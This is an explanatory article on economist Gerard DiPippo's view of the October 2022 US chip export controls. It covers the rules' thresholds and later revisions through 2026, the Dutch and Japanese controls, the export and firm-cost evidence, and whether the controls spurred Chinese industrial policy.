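# Gerard DiPippo's assessment of the October 2022 US chip export controls

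## The October 2022 controls and DiPippo's position as an analyst

Gerard DiPippo is an economist and former US intelligence analyst who studies China's economy and how states use trade and finance as instruments of power. In October 2022 he was a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. That month the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. It used export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence.

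By August 2026 DiPippo had become critical of the controls. On Trivium China's podcast episode *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching*, he said that US restrictions, particularly those on chips after 2022, had "triggered a massive industrial policy response" in China. Industrial policy is state support, such as subsidies, cheap credit or procurement, for industries that a government wants to build up. DiPippo thinks a contest of that kind favours China because its institutions are better suited to it, and that Western governments will probably have to rely less on export controls than they have so far. His judgement concerns China's reaction, and the controls could still have slowed Chinese chipmakers.

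DiPippo spent 11 years in the US intelligence community, partly as a senior economic analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency. According to his ChinaFile biography, he was deputy national intelligence officer for economic issues at the National Intelligence Council from 2018 to 2021, and directed the intelligence agencies' economic work on East Asia. Washington took measures against the Chinese telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei during those years. After CSIS, he worked at Bloomberg Economics and the RAND China Research Center, and he is now Director of Global Macro at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. His recent work there deals with chokepoints, which are goods or technologies with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can pressure buyers. He looks for them especially among intermediate goods, which are used to make other goods, such as industrial chemicals or battery materials.

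DiPippo is a China economist, not a chip engineer or an export lawyer. His opinion deserves the most weight on incentives, state spending and trade, and less on what a particular chipmaking machine can produce.

### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the new rules on 7 October 2022. The legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), begins with the chips.

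An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip passed two tests. One concerned communication: the chip could exchange 600 gigabytes or more per second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out ordinary working memory. The other concerned computing performance, which BIS measured as

operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation ≥ 4,800.

The multiplication puts chips on a single scale whatever the precision of their arithmetic. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992. BIS had set both thresholds just low enough to cover the A100, whose links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

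In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen, then a colleague of DiPippo's, explained the reason for the communication test. Data centres join thousands of chips with very fast links to train large models. A powerful chip that works alone, such as one in a games console, stayed legal to sell. In hindsight, the test had an obvious weakness, because a designer could slow a chip's links, leave its computing power unchanged and go on selling it.

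BIS added a control on supercomputers, which it defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power (100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers), or 200 petaflops of single-precision power, within 41,600 cubic feet. A seller who knew that a shipment would end up in a Chinese supercomputer needed a licence even for some chips that fell short of the two chip thresholds.

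Much of the rule deals with the possibility that China could make for itself what it could no longer buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set limits for Chinese chip factories, which its press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives as follows:

| Type of chip | Use | A factory passes the limit if it makes |
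|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processing data | Chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below |
| DRAM | Short-term memory | Chips with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less |
| NAND flash | Long-term storage | Chips with 128 layers or more |

The nanometre figures for logic chips refer to generations of manufacturing technology, called "nodes", and a smaller figure means a more advanced node. Non-planar transistors stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Half-pitch is half the spacing between repeated features on a memory chip.

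BIS controlled chipmaking equipment in two ways. It put certain advanced machines on its control list, so any shipment of them to China needed a licence. It also required a licence for any item covered by US export rules, however ordinary, if the seller knew it would help develop or produce chips at a factory making chips beyond the limits. For some goods, sellers needed a licence even if they could not find out what the factory made. They also needed licences to supply parts to Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines.

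The controls were formally licensing requirements, but BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", and Allen described the result for high-end chips as effectively a ban. BIS reviewed applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or certain partner countries.

The controls also required US persons, including citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence to support chip production beyond the limits at a Chinese factory, even if the goods involved fell outside US export rules. Support included shipping an item, arranging its shipment and servicing it. Allen noted that chipmaking machines need constant on-site advice, troubleshooting and repair from the supplier's staff. Without those staff, a factory may have to slow down or stop even if it keeps its machines. Earlier controls on US persons generally applied only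 if the person knew that the work served a weapons programme or another prohibited use. BIS dropped that requirement for the new controls, arguing that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian research and industry to the armed forces, had made such knowledge hard to obtain.

The last main part is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The factory uses American machines and the designers probably used American software, so if the chip passes the two thresholds, the factory needs a US licence to deliver it, even though the chip never enters the United States. According to Allen, no advanced chip factory anywhere could do without US equipment, which gave the rule an almost worldwide reach.

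BIS wrote one such rule for advanced chips and another for supercomputers. It also widened an existing rule for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The 28 included seven national supercomputing centres, the chip designer Phytium and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

Under the October 2022 controls, a foreign company could still sell chipmaking machines to China if it made them outside the United States and no US person took part. Washington therefore wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls.

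The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the restriction on US persons on 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October. A temporary licence, valid until April 2023, let many foreign companies continue assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere. BIS expected about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, about 1,600 of them for the chips and computers.

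### Military denial and the largest possible lead

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls on military grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, to speed up military decisions, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens as a human rights concern. Its most concrete example was the National University of Defense Technology, which had used US processors to build the supercomputers TianHe-1A and TianHe-2. The US government believed these machines were used for nuclear explosive work.

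Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described a wider aim, saying the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In the same speech, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he named computing, including chips and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade.

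That broke with Washington's earlier policy of trying to stay about two nodes ahead of China. As American industry moved to a new generation of chips, China could buy equipment for an older one, so the gap stayed roughly constant. The 2022 limits do not move in this way. If the line stays at 14 nanometres while the frontier advances, the intended gap widens every year. China had also already reached that line. SMIC, its most advanced maker of logic chips, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres in 2022, eight years after Intel, and the new rules cut off even older equipment for that production line. Allen concluded that Washington now meant to "actively degrade China's technological maturity below its current level".

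The two aims are compatible up to a point. Washington had already tried blocking only military buyers. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to the defence university and other military supercomputing centres, but according to Allen the university kept getting them through shell companies. If narrow bans are that easy to evade, the military aim alone is reason enough to ban sales to the whole country.

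The two aims have to be measured differently, though. The test of military denial is which chips the Chinese armed forces can still get. Sullivan's aim, the largest possible lead, depends on how fast Chinese companies are advancing, so any Chinese state spending that the controls provoked counts against them. DiPippo's August 2026 judgement applies mostly to Sullivan's aim.

### How the rules have changed since 2022

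BIS has rewritten the chip rules several times. The 2023 and 2024 entries in the list below draw on CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher.

- October 2023: BIS dropped the communication test, which Nvidia had sidestepped with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links for the Chinese market. It brought in a measure of performance per unit of chip area, so that a chip with a score as low as 1,600 could need a licence if it was dense enough. It also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries to make diversion harder.
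- December 2024: BIS banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. It applied a foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List.
- January to May 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
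- April to July 2025: the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits, and then reversed itself and promised to grant the licences.
- September 2025: BIS extended Entity List restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones (the 50 percent rule), and later suspended the change.
- December 2025: President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government.
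- January 2026: BIS put that decision into its rules and moved chips of the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips and tightened controls on shipments to five countries where it saw a risk of diversion.

The H200 decision was a large step back from the policy of 2022. The H200 scores nearly 16,000 on the original rule's formula, more than three times the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the new licensing policy, arriving just as Congress was taking up limits on cloud access, sent mixed signals about Washington's goals. Permission to sell has not guaranteed sales, because Beijing has reportedly told companies that it will approve H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions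 Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*.

The November rule, by contrast, tightens the controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the controls on physical shipments did not stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, an unusual arrangement for a Commerce regulation. The rule took effect on 19 November.

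Under the rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than 12 million units of computing performance to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The unit is operations multiplied by bit length, as in 2022, and the limit equals about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has American headquarters or an American parent. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

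On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, to the Entity List along with six other Southeast Asian organisations. The policy of licensing H200 sales was still in place at the start of December. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, treat its withdrawal as one of several scenarios. They think Washington will most likely keep wavering between selling and restricting, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

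## What DiPippo said in 2022 and 2023 about China, allies and US firms

Soon after BIS issued the October 2022 controls, DiPippo discussed them on CSIS's ChinaPower podcast with Emily Benson, a CSIS colleague who had worked on export controls and sanctions law. The episode, *Controlling China’s Access to Semiconductors*, probably dates from late October or early November 2022, since it falls in the series between an interview previewing the Chinese Communist Party's October congress and one reviewing it.

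Benson and DiPippo said the rules would affect large parts of China's technology industry. They described American chips as an essential tool of US economic policy towards China. They also discussed the controls' economic and political effects in China and on chip companies elsewhere that depend on Chinese customers. The published summary attributes every point to them jointly, so it is weak evidence of DiPippo's own views. It gives no figure for the companies' losses.

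In Asia Times' *US chipping away at semiconductor supply chains*, Benson described the rules more narrowly under her own name, as an attempt to block Chinese access to high-end AI chips. Both descriptions can be right. Cloud companies, AI developers and advanced chip factories all needed something the rules restricted, but the rules didn't cover the older kinds of chip that makers of cars and household appliances mostly use.

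### The record trade figures of 2022

In February 2023, DiPippo and other China specialists answered a question from the online magazine ChinaFile about new trade figures. US-China goods trade had reached a record $690.6 billion in 2022, despite tariffs and the new chip controls. US imports from China had grown 6.3 percent to $536.8 billion, and exports to China had grown 1.6 percent to $153.8 billion.

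In ChinaFile's *U.S.-China Trade Stayed Robust in 2022. Will That Last?*, DiPippo called 2022 an abnormal year because Americans were still returning to pre-pandemic spending habits and inflation had raised the dollar value of goods, even when the number of goods did not rise. Imports of Chinese laptops fell 15 percent by volume, video game consoles 12 percent and smartphones 2 percent. Together, those three products were worth $120 billion.

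He also found the trade less impressive relative to the size of the two economies. Both imports and exports had shrunk relative to GDP since the trade war began, and China's share of US imports had dropped from 22 percent in mid-2018 to 17 percent at the end of 2022. But he added that the import figures understate how much Americans buy from Chinese firms, because companies had moved the final assembly of some goods to Southeast Asia and Mexico while still using Chinese parts.

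Weisi Xie, another ChinaFile contributor, extended DiPippo's point to exports by noting that prices of US exports to the world rose 13.1 percent in 2022. If prices of goods sold to China rose as much, a 1.6 percent increase in value means that the volume fell by about a tenth.

DiPippo's warning about the headline total applies especially to the chip controls, though he did not discuss them directly in this exchange. The growth rates imply that total trade rose by about $34 billion in 2022. If, for illustration, chips and chipmaking equipment made up a tenth of US exports to China, they would have been worth about $15 billion a year. Because the controls began in October, even a complete halt to those exports would have removed less than $4 billion from the 2022 total, and trade would still have set a record. Nearly four-fifths of the total consisted of imports from China, which the controls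 did not restrict.

The export figures also omit many American sales. When Nvidia sells a chip made in Taiwan to a Chinese customer, the chip may never pass through the United States, in which case US trade statistics do not count it as an export. Measuring the effect of the controls therefore requires data on particular products from several exporting countries. In the same exchange, David Dollar made a similar argument about earlier measures. He said total trade had barely changed in response to them, but US imports of Chinese chips or telecoms equipment had fallen by more than half between 2018 and 2021.

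DiPippo expected the two economies to separate slowly. They had taken about 20 years to become so dependent on each other, he wrote, and undoing that would be costly and probably take many years. He thought the new industrial policies in the United States and elsewhere would have some effect in the medium term but were probably too weak to move whole supply chains out of China. He expected American firms that were in China for its domestic market to be reluctant to leave. But he also wrote that "economic incentives do not necessarily trump national security concerns". Goods trade fell to about $575 billion in 2023, which fits his view that 2022 was an unusual year. Neither the fall nor the 2022 record shows much about the effect of the chip controls.

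### Why Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan

A chip factory needs machines to deposit thin layers of material, print patterns on them, etch parts of them away and inspect the result. According to DigiTimes, American companies hold most of the world market for deposition, etching and inspection machines, and for those used in several other steps. Chipmakers buy lithography machines, which do the printing, mainly from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan.

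If Washington blocks the sale of an American etching machine, a Chinese factory may be able to buy a similar one from Tokyo Electron in Japan. The American company then loses the sale with little harm to the factory. Lithography is different because the United States makes hardly any of the machines. It can instead threaten to withhold American parts and staff, or persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse the sale.

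The three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, complained to the press that the October 2022 controls could cause them to lose market share to Tokyo Electron and to ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition machines.

In July 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch to cancel a licence for the sale of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the most advanced kind, to SMIC, according to Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a CSIS study of the equipment industry based on Chinese policy documents and company accounts. The Biden administration wanted much more in 2022, and it imposed its own controls before it had secured either government's support.

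In late January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the United States in restricting chipmaking equipment. Some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding" because the three governments had not settled some details, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. The governments did not publish the terms, so the national rules that followed give the best idea of what they agreed. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and required licences for 23 types of technology. The Dutch rules took effect that September and covered a small number of products, including ASML's better deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which are one generation older than extreme ultraviolet machines.

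These rules left gaps. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that neither country named China as a country of concern, and that Japan had nothing like the US Entity List. In *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) divide export controls into four kinds: controls on listed goods, particular users, particular uses and services. The October 2022 controls used all four. Controls on listed goods can stop the delivery of a new machine, but on their own they do not stop engineers from repairing an old one or prevent an unlisted machine from reaching an advanced factory.

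DiPippo's ChinaFile contribution appeared a few weeks after the understanding but does not mention it. His general point that security concerns can override commercial ones fits the Dutch and Japanese decisions well, since both governments restricted some of their own companies' sales to a large market.

### What happened to chip and equipment exports

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's research service, is the most detailed attempt to measure how exporters in different countries responded. It uses monthly data on exports of 32 chip-related products from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. It covers four rounds of US controls, including those of October 2022 and the update that took effect in November 2023, but excludes additions to the Entity List.

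Exports can rise or fall for many reasons, so the economists made three comparisons at once: before and after the controls, China and other destinations, and controlled and uncontrolled products. In simplified form, their main model is

log of expected exports = β × After × China × Controlled + other factors.

The variables After, China and Controlled each equal 1 or 0. All three equal 1 only for a controlled product going to China after the controls began, and β measures how unusual those shipments were. The "other factors" account for changes such as a general slump in trade with China or a new factory in Japan that raises exports everywhere. The percentage change is e^β − 1. For chipmaking equipment from countries other than the United States, β was 0.508, an increase of 66 percent.

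That increase is worth about $11.5 billion a year. Equipment exports to China rose by 139 percent from the EU, 94 percent from Singapore and 65 percent from Japan. Taiwan's equipment exports to China fell by 38 percent and its chip exports by 26 percent, which the economists attribute to Taiwan's close ties with the American chip industry. US chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 percent, depending on the method, though the 22 percent estimate is only weakly statistically significant. The economists found no significant change in US equipment exports.

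The results support the American toolmakers' fear that foreign rivals would gain, but the 66 percent is an uncertain measure of leakage. China was building chip factories rapidly, and the model cannot fully separate its growing demand for particular machines from the effect of the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for Chinese demand in broader product groups, the increase shrank to about 37 percent, though it remained statistically significant. Their trade data also do not distinguish one type of machine from another. ASML's Chinese customers reportedly bought more of its older machines, which remained legal, after losing access to its best ones. Such sales raise Dutch exports without breaching any control.

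The timing also suggests that leakage was not the only cause of the rise in other countries' equipment exports. The economists link the October 2022 controls to a 28 percent rise and those of November 2023 to a 74 percent rise, although the Dutch and Japanese rules were already in force by then. If Chinese factories had only been replacing American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones, those rules should have slowed the trade. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that Chinese buyers were also rushing to get machines before governments tightened the rules again. China's total imports of chipmaking equipment nearly doubled in the year to December 2023, far more than a change of supplier would explain.

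### The cost to US firms

Benson and DiPippo had brought up the position of companies that rely on Chinese buyers. The best-known estimate of what export controls cost such companies is in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The economists studied what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists.

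They examined stock returns in 250 cases between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. In the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares did 2.5 percent worse than a standard model of stock returns predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion in total. That total covers announcements spread over more than a decade and does not measure the effect of the October 2022 controls.

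The economists also found that the suppliers' revenues fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, while capital investment did not change significantly. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers who were not on any list, and took on at least 60 percent fewer new ones. In *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), the same economists suggest that the suppliers had become more aware of political risk, or feared that other Chinese buyers would pass goods on to the listed ones. Three years later the suppliers had still not made up for the lost customers at home or in allied countries.

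*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a study published by the US Census Bureau, found a similar spillover after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American firms also sold less of their other products and less to other countries. That makes the New York result more believable, although Russia was a much smaller customer for American technology than China.

Other figures in the debate are weaker evidence. CEPA's *The US Goes All In on China Chip Controls* reports that 30 chip stocks lost a combined $73 billion after the October 2023 update, but this figure doesn't account for other reasons share prices may have moved. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models four scenarios in which American chip companies lose between 10 and 100 percent of their Chinese revenue. Those percentages are assumptions used to estimate the effects on research spending and jobs.

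Allen's revenue data seem to contradict the New York study. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together increased their revenue faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimated. ASML and the two leading Japanese toolmakers also did better in China than elsewhere. American toolmakers continued to sell more to China after the controls and became more dependent on Chinese customers.

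The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they measure different things. Crosignani and colleagues compared affected companies with similar ones, so a company can grow and still earn 8.6 percent less than it would have without the controls. Allen counted actual revenue at three companies in one unusually busy industry, which doesn't measure what they would have sold without the controls. The New York figures cover many industries, so we can't tell from them whether toolmakers in particular suffered.

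Allen also thinks some of the revenue came early. Chinese chipmakers expected tighter controls every year and bought machines ahead of time, many of which were probably still uninstalled in 2024. The chief executives of ASML and ASM International told investors in July 2024 that Chinese purchases would probably slow while customers absorbed what they had bought. If so, a few good years after 2022 are poor evidence that the controls cost the industry little. But Allen expects the longer-term loss to be small, because he thinks the world will need roughly the same number of advanced chips wherever companies make them, and factories in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will buy the machines that China cannot.

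American workers may have lost more than American shareholders. Allen compared the three toolmakers' equipment sales in China with all US exports of such equipment to China. The sales were 1.1 times the exports in 2016, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. People in the industry told him that much of the shift to production abroad began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. KLA and Applied Materials have committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its biggest factory in Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule of December 2024 limited this workaround.

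Some defenders of the controls reject lost sales as the right measure. Marco Macchiavelli, one of the New York study's economists, had argued that the controls hurt American companies' profits. A reply in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* accepts this but argues that it matters more whether foreign competitors gain on American ones, so controls have to cut off supplies from other countries too. On that measure the trade data look bad for Washington, since the EU's share of China's equipment imports grew in 2023 and 2024 while the American share shrank. But trade data record where a machine was shipped from, and some of the extra machines that reached China from Singapore probably came from American companies' factories.

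## DiPippo's later judgement that the controls spurred Chinese industrial policy

In August 2026, Andrew Polk, the host of Trivium China's podcast, asked DiPippo whether China had overreached by restricting rare earth exports, since buyers were now looking for other suppliers. DiPippo replied that the reaction to watch was how governments responded, because no single company can make money by building a second supply chain and little happens unless a state pays for it. He said the United States had "clearly" provoked such a reaction in China, first with the early Entity List cases and then with the chip controls.

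DiPippo argues that when a Chinese company loses an American supplier, officials in Beijing realise that other companies could lose theirs. The state then pays for domestic substitutes that few investors would have backed while the foreign product was still for sale. He thinks Beijing's preoccupation with secure supply chains came mainly from this kind of insecurity, which he attributes to the ZTE and Huawei cases and the trade war. He gave no figure on the podcast for China's spending in response, or for the share he attributes to the October 2022 controls.

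His written work is more cautious. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND report on how China's industrial policy works, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) say that China had long wanted to rely less on imported technology. They say the 2018 ban on selling components to ZTE, the restrictions on Huawei and the later chip controls made that aim urgent.

### Why he thinks China has the advantage

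On the podcast, DiPippo said that US law lets presidents and agencies ban things largely at their own discretion, through export controls or rules against foreign technology in American networks. They have much less discretion over money, which Congress has to provide. Outside defence, he could think of only two big exceptions, the Inflation Reduction Act and the CHIPS Act, both from 2022. He thinks the United States could afford more industrial policy, and he takes its failure to pay for it as a sign of what it really prefers.

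China can direct its state-owned banks to lend, and it has thousands of government investment funds. DiPippo and colleagues cite a 2022 CSIS study by DiPippo, Ilaria Mazzocco and Scott Kennedy, which put Chinese industrial policy spending at more than 1.7 percent of GDP in 2019, compared with 0.39 percent in the United States and 0.67 percent in South Korea. The International Monetary Fund has since estimated that China spent about 4 percent of GDP in 2023. DiPippo and colleagues suspect that this is too high, because it assumes that unlisted companies receive support at the same rate as listed ones.

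The support reaches chip companies in several ways. The best known is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which buys stakes in them. It is a "guidance fund", meaning the government provides the initial money and sets the priorities, professional managers pick the investments, and private investors often join in. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, its first round backed SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the chip-equipment maker Naura, among others.

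Chip companies also get tax holidays lasting several years, and any qualifying company that spends ¥100 on research can deduct ¥200 from its taxable profit. At the standard 25 percent rate, that saves it ¥25 more than an ordinary deduction would.

The state also creates demand for Chinese products. Government offices have to buy computers and software that meet Beijing's "secure and controllable" standards, which steers them away from foreign products. Standards that Beijing introduced in September 2025 give Chinese-made goods a 20 percent price advantage in bids for government contracts. Beijing also pays most of the premium for insurance that covers buyers if newly developed machinery fails. This matters in chipmaking, where factory managers have good reason not to be the first to try an unproven tool.

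DiPippo's contrast fits chips less well, because Congress did spend money on them. The CHIPS Act set aside about $53 billion for the industry, most of it over five years. The Cipher Brief cites an industry association's estimate of well over $150 billion in Chinese government money for chips between 2014 and 2030, or about $9 billion a year. The American figure leaves out a tax credit for chip factories, and the Chinese one probably misses much of the cheap credit. Still, the yearly amounts are closer than his remarks suggest. The clearer difference is persistence, as China began in 2014 and has renewed its main fund twice. His contrast works better for products such as cheap industrial chemicals, for which he knows of no American programme.

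His own report also contains much evidence that Chinese industrial policy wastes money. In 2022, investigators accused senior Big Fund managers of steering billions to favoured companies and embezzling state money. The chip company Wuhan Hongxin collapsed after receiving large sums of public money. More than half of local guidance funds required start-ups to buy back the fund's shares if they missed a revenue or listing target, which made the investment close to a loan. The funds typically ran for six or seven years, while many companies developing difficult technology need 12 to 15. Local funds also had to invest in their own area, even if it had no promising companies.

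Chinese industrial policy also had successes, such as the Big Fund's first round, which reported a return of 125 percent between 2014 and 2019. DiPippo and colleagues suggest that some of the waste resulted from a system in which cities and companies competed hard, which also brought costs down quickly. This defence fits electric vehicles and solar panels, where many producers could enter and learn by making more, better than it fits advanced chips, because companies can't learn to use lithography machines they aren't allowed to buy.

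### How slow growth and technological gains coexist

In a February 2025 RAND commentary, *Focus on the New Economy, Not the Old*, DiPippo addressed how China can afford its industrial policy even though its economy has slowed. RAND's *China's Economy* (2025), a newsletter that presented the piece, reports his view that the popular accounts of China's decline and of its growing technological power are both true.

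China's property and construction sectors shrank after 2020, when Beijing limited how much developers could borrow. Local governments also lost income, because they had relied partly on selling land to those developers. But what China's statistics bureau calls the "three new" economies (new industries, new types of business and new business models) grew by about 10 percent a year between 2016 and 2024, according to the IMF (2026).

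Suppose, as a made-up example, that the new economy is a fifth of the total and grows 10 percent a year, which adds 2 percentage points to national growth. If the other four-fifths grows 8 percent, it adds 6.4 points and the whole economy grows 8.4 percent. If growth in the old part then drops to 3 percent, it adds only 2.4 points, and national growth falls to 4.4 percent although the new part hasn't slowed. The old economy still contributes more than the new one in this example. DiPippo (2025) showed the same for China in *Focus on the New, Not the Old*, the slides for a talk that April.

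The slides also showed that investment in electronics grew much faster than overall investment between 2019 and 2024, and that real estate ranked last. Chinese manufacturing had overtaken American manufacturing in dollar terms, even though China's total GDP had stopped catching up.

Weak GDP growth is poor evidence that the chip controls are working, because the spending involved is small for an economy of China's size and Beijing can protect it while cutting elsewhere. But rapid growth in the new economy is equally poor evidence that the controls backfired, because most of it has little to do with chips. DiPippo's ranking of China's share of world exports in 2023 shows that its shares for solar panels, batteries and electric cars were all higher than its share of goods exports overall, while its share for chips was lower.

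### Whether the controls caused the spending

The dates and sizes of the Big Fund's three rounds provide a rough test of whether the controls spurred Chinese industrial policy. The amounts below come from DiPippo and colleagues, and the percentages are shares of China's official GDP in the year of each round, which was about ¥64 trillion, ¥99 trillion and ¥135 trillion.

| Round | Size | Share of that year's GDP | US measures by then |
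|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ¥139 billion | 0.22% | None of the ZTE, Huawei or chip controls |
| 2019 | ¥200 billion | 0.20% | ZTE ban, Huawei on the Entity List |
| 2024 | ¥344 billion | 0.25% | October 2022 controls and 2023 update |

In yuan, the third round is slightly larger than the first two together, but that comparison may overstate the reaction to the October 2022 controls. The rounds came five years apart, so a new one was probably due around 2024 whatever Washington did, and the economy had more than doubled in size since 2014. Relative to GDP, the 2019 round was no bigger than the first, even though it followed the two cases that DiPippo considers formative. The 2024 round was about a quarter bigger than the 2019 round by the same measure, and the controls need not explain all of that modest increase. ChinaTalk links the 2024 round to the launch of ChatGPT, and the 2019 round to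 AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. According to ChinaTalk, American restrictions also sped up the spending.

The Big Fund is only one channel of state support, but others have shrunk since 2022. DiPippo and colleagues added up the subsidies that 5,377 companies listed in China reported. The total rose from about ¥80 billion in 2013 to ¥240 billion in 2022, then fell to ¥182 billion in 2025. Corporate tax breaks, which they estimated by comparing what companies paid with the standard rate, also peaked in 2022, at about ¥367 billion. Manufacturers and IT companies had the largest subsidy cuts in 2024.

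These figures cover every industry, so they could hide an increase for chips. DiPippo and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the shortage of public money. Beijing has been replacing cash with investment funds, directed lending and orders to buy Chinese products, and the companies that must follow those orders bear part of their cost. Overall subsidies to listed companies did not surge after 2022, so if the controls did set off a massive response, it took the form of a shift towards chips and these cheaper tools.

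Gregory Allen doubts that the controls started any of this industrial policy. His CSIS study of the equipment industry notes that the Big Fund invested in the Chinese toolmaker AMEC in 2015 and that Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, both before the Biden administration's controls. The AMEC example is stronger because Washington had already put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List by 2021. DiPippo counts the early listings among the causes, so the support for Naura could be part of the reaction he describes.

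The broader history supports Allen's view. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* dates the most ambitious phase of China's chip policy to 2014 and 2015, when Beijing set out to supply 70 percent of the country's chips from domestic production by the end of 2025. The controls came years later, so they cannot have prompted that target.

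Still, Allen and DiPippo disagree less than it first appears. In a CSIS paper on Huawei's return to advanced smartphones, Allen called the ZTE and Huawei controls a landmark for China's national security officials, but noted that self-sufficiency in chips was already a top priority. DiPippo agreed on the podcast that the focus on supply chain security goes back to "probably around 2019", three years before the October 2022 controls. By his dating, the October 2022 controls reinforced a policy Beijing had already adopted.

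Two other measures in the RAND report fit the earlier date. The first comes from a study by the economists Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, who sorted about 3 million Chinese government documents. DiPippo and colleagues cite it as evidence that the share dealing with industrial policy has surged since 2018. The documents end in 2022, so they can't show whether the chip controls added to the surge. The second is the RAND team's own count of phrases for 13 policy goals in widely downloaded Chinese journal articles. Mentions of self-reliance grew the most between 2015 and 2025, and mentions of jobs and wages grew the least. The comparison uses only those two years, so it doesn't show when in the decade the change happened.

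The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese chip buyers, an effect that doesn't show up in government budgets. Before the American restrictions, a Chinese phone maker or chip factory had little reason to accept a worse domestic product. CSIS's article on the localisation drive argues that the controls introduced the risk that these companies would lose access to high-end foreign chips altogether. Buying from a domestic supplier then became a kind of insurance. State money had struggled to create this demand for domestic products. For chips, this may be the strongest version of DiPippo's argument, although he didn't make it on the podcast.

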